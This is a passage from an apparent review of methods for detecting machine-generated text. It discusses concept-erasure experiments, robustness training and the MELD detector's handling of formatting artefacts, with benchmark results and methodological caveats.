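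But the gap does not measure how many artefacts are left, because the collections mix abstracts, introductions and peer reviews, and their machine texts come from different models. A detector that had learned only real features of ChatGPT's writing would also do worse on text from GPT-2.

Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, tried to delete such leftover cues from the model's representations. They too had first collapsed line breaks and repeated spaces. A simple classifier on top of RoBERTa's representations was almost perfect on the kind of text it was trained on, but averaged 73.0% on other kinds in the SemEval data.

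Three kinds of deletion were tried. The first switched off attention heads, the components through which a model relates one token to others. The second removed individual coordinates of the representation, chosen by testing which removals helped. The third used LEACE, a projection that moves the average representations of different classes to the same point, so no linear classifier can recover the erased property better than a constant guess. The most useful property to erase was a sentence's top-level structure.

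The first column of results below covers new kinds of text in the SemEval data. The other columns come from a second dataset, GPT-3D, where the classifier was trained on one combination of text type and generator and tested on the rest. Phi-2 is a larger language model.

| Deletion | RoBERTa, SemEval | RoBERTa, GPT-3D | BERT, GPT-3D | Phi-2, GPT-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 70.1% | 71.1% | 86.7% |
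| Heads in the first layer | 76.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
| Sentence structure | 75.1% | 73.1% | 70.9% | 86.1% |
| Selected heads | 74.3% | 79.2% | 73.1% | – |
| Selected coordinates | 74.5% | 72.8% | 85.2% | 86.7% |

The two largest gains, 14 points for BERT and 9 for RoBERTa, are the least trustworthy. Kuznetsov and colleagues selected the heads using a sample that covered every text type and generator in GPT-3D, and the coordinates using two of its three text types. The gain did not carry over when they moved a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-3D to the SemEval data. The classifier scored 76.4% with nothing deleted, 75.6% without the selected heads and 75.4% without the selected coordinates.

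Erasing sentence structure needed no examples from the target data and improved RoBERTa by two or three points, but it did nothing for BERT or Phi-2. Of the ten properties tested, sentence structure was the best one to erase. In the SemEval data, the effect of erasing it ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 12.6, depending on the training and test texts.

The reversing feature that Gao and colleagues found suggests why deleting a fixed set of features may not transfer from one kind of text to another. Such a feature misleads the detector on literary imitations, but deleting it also removes good evidence about ordinary writing.

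### Training for stability

Other researchers train the whole detector to give stable answers. *Kill two birds with one stone* (2025) adds noise to the representations during training and reports an average accuracy of 86.1% on seven unseen combinations of text source and generator, at least 5.55 points above the alternatives.

*A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) pursues the same aim more directly, by training the detector to represent machine texts similarly across subjects and generators. *DEER* (2025) gives nearly the opposite diagnosis, that detectors fail on new domains partly because training on many domains loses knowledge specific to each. It keeps that knowledge in separate modules and improves F1 on unseen datasets by 2.92 points. Scores on new data can rise whether a method preserves or suppresses domain-specific features, so a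 higher score is weak evidence that a detector has stopped using an artefact.

Adversarial training has a poor record on newer generators. Changes in line breaks hardly affected RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing model, but it missed most of the arXiv abstracts. *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested RADAR on text from four recent chat models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, RADAR caught 1.3% of the machine texts.

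Their own detector, MELD, combines several of the remedies. Its training data includes about 1.25 million pairs of a human passage from arXiv and a machine rewrite. In these pairs they found the same artefact as Voznyuk and Grabovoy. The human passage could be distinguished from the rewrite by the density of line breaks alone in 93% of pairs. Adding and removing line breaks at random cut this to 56%. They also penalised the model when its score differed between two formats of the same text, and automatically stripped formatting from every text before running the detector on it.

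Stripping reduced formatting-related errors more than the training penalty did. Without stripping, MELD wrongly flagged 1.6% of human texts in the worst of several formats, or 8.6% if it had been trained without the penalty. With stripping, both versions wrongly flagged 0.5%. These figures appear to correspond to 3, 16 and 1 of 186 documents. In a separate test, stripping cut the worst error rate of another detector, ModernBERT-Detect, from 7.7% to 0.8% without retraining.

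The pairs also helped. When Li and colleagues removed one member of every pair, the share of machine texts that MELD detected fell from 98.3% to 94.6%. When they removed a similar amount of data in complete pairs, the share fell only to 96.7%. This resembles the benefit of contrasting pairs in fact verification, although the test texts came from the same sources as the training data.

MELD's gains held up well on new generators. It caught 99.7% of the texts from the four chat models, again wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. However, its training data included text from older models in the same four families, as well as RAID, the benchmark that supplied the types of text. MELD also caught 98% of the texts from two DeepSeek models, a harder test because no model from that family was used in training. But those texts were rewrites of arXiv passages made with the same prompts as the training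 data, so only the generator was new.

Evidence on new sources is more mixed. The paper presents five public benchmarks as held out but lists three of them (MAGE, M4GT-Bench and DetectRL) among its training sources, so presumably only their test texts were new. MELD's AUROC was 0.999 on HC3 and 0.994 on Ghostbuster, the two that were entirely absent from training. It was lower on Beemo (0.82), where experts had edited the machine texts, and on TuringBench (0.80), which contains output from models of around 2019. It was also lower on M4GT-Bench (0.775), despite the related training data.

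Li and colleagues left one known difference in place. Words average 5.83 characters in one class of their arXiv pairs and 6.09 in the other. Language models may generally tend to use longer words, in which case word length is a valid signal for MELD, or the difference may come from the prompts, several of which specified formal or academic prose. Testing MELD on human and machine texts with the same average word length would show how much it depends on word length.
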